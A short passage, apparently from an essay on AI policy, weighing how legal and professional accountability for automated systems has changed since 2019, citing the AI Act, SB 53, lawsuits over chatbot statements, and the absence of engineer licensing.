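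*Legal and professional accountability* has changed most, at least on paper. In 2019 neither the AI Act nor SB 53 existed, and no state had sued a company over what its chatbot told people. But the EU's oversight duties for benefits tools don't start until December 2027, and the Polish and New York cases show that a legal duty can exist for years with little effect. Professional accountability has hardly improved, since the engineers who set the fraud tool's threshold still don't need the kind of licence Mittelstadt recommended.
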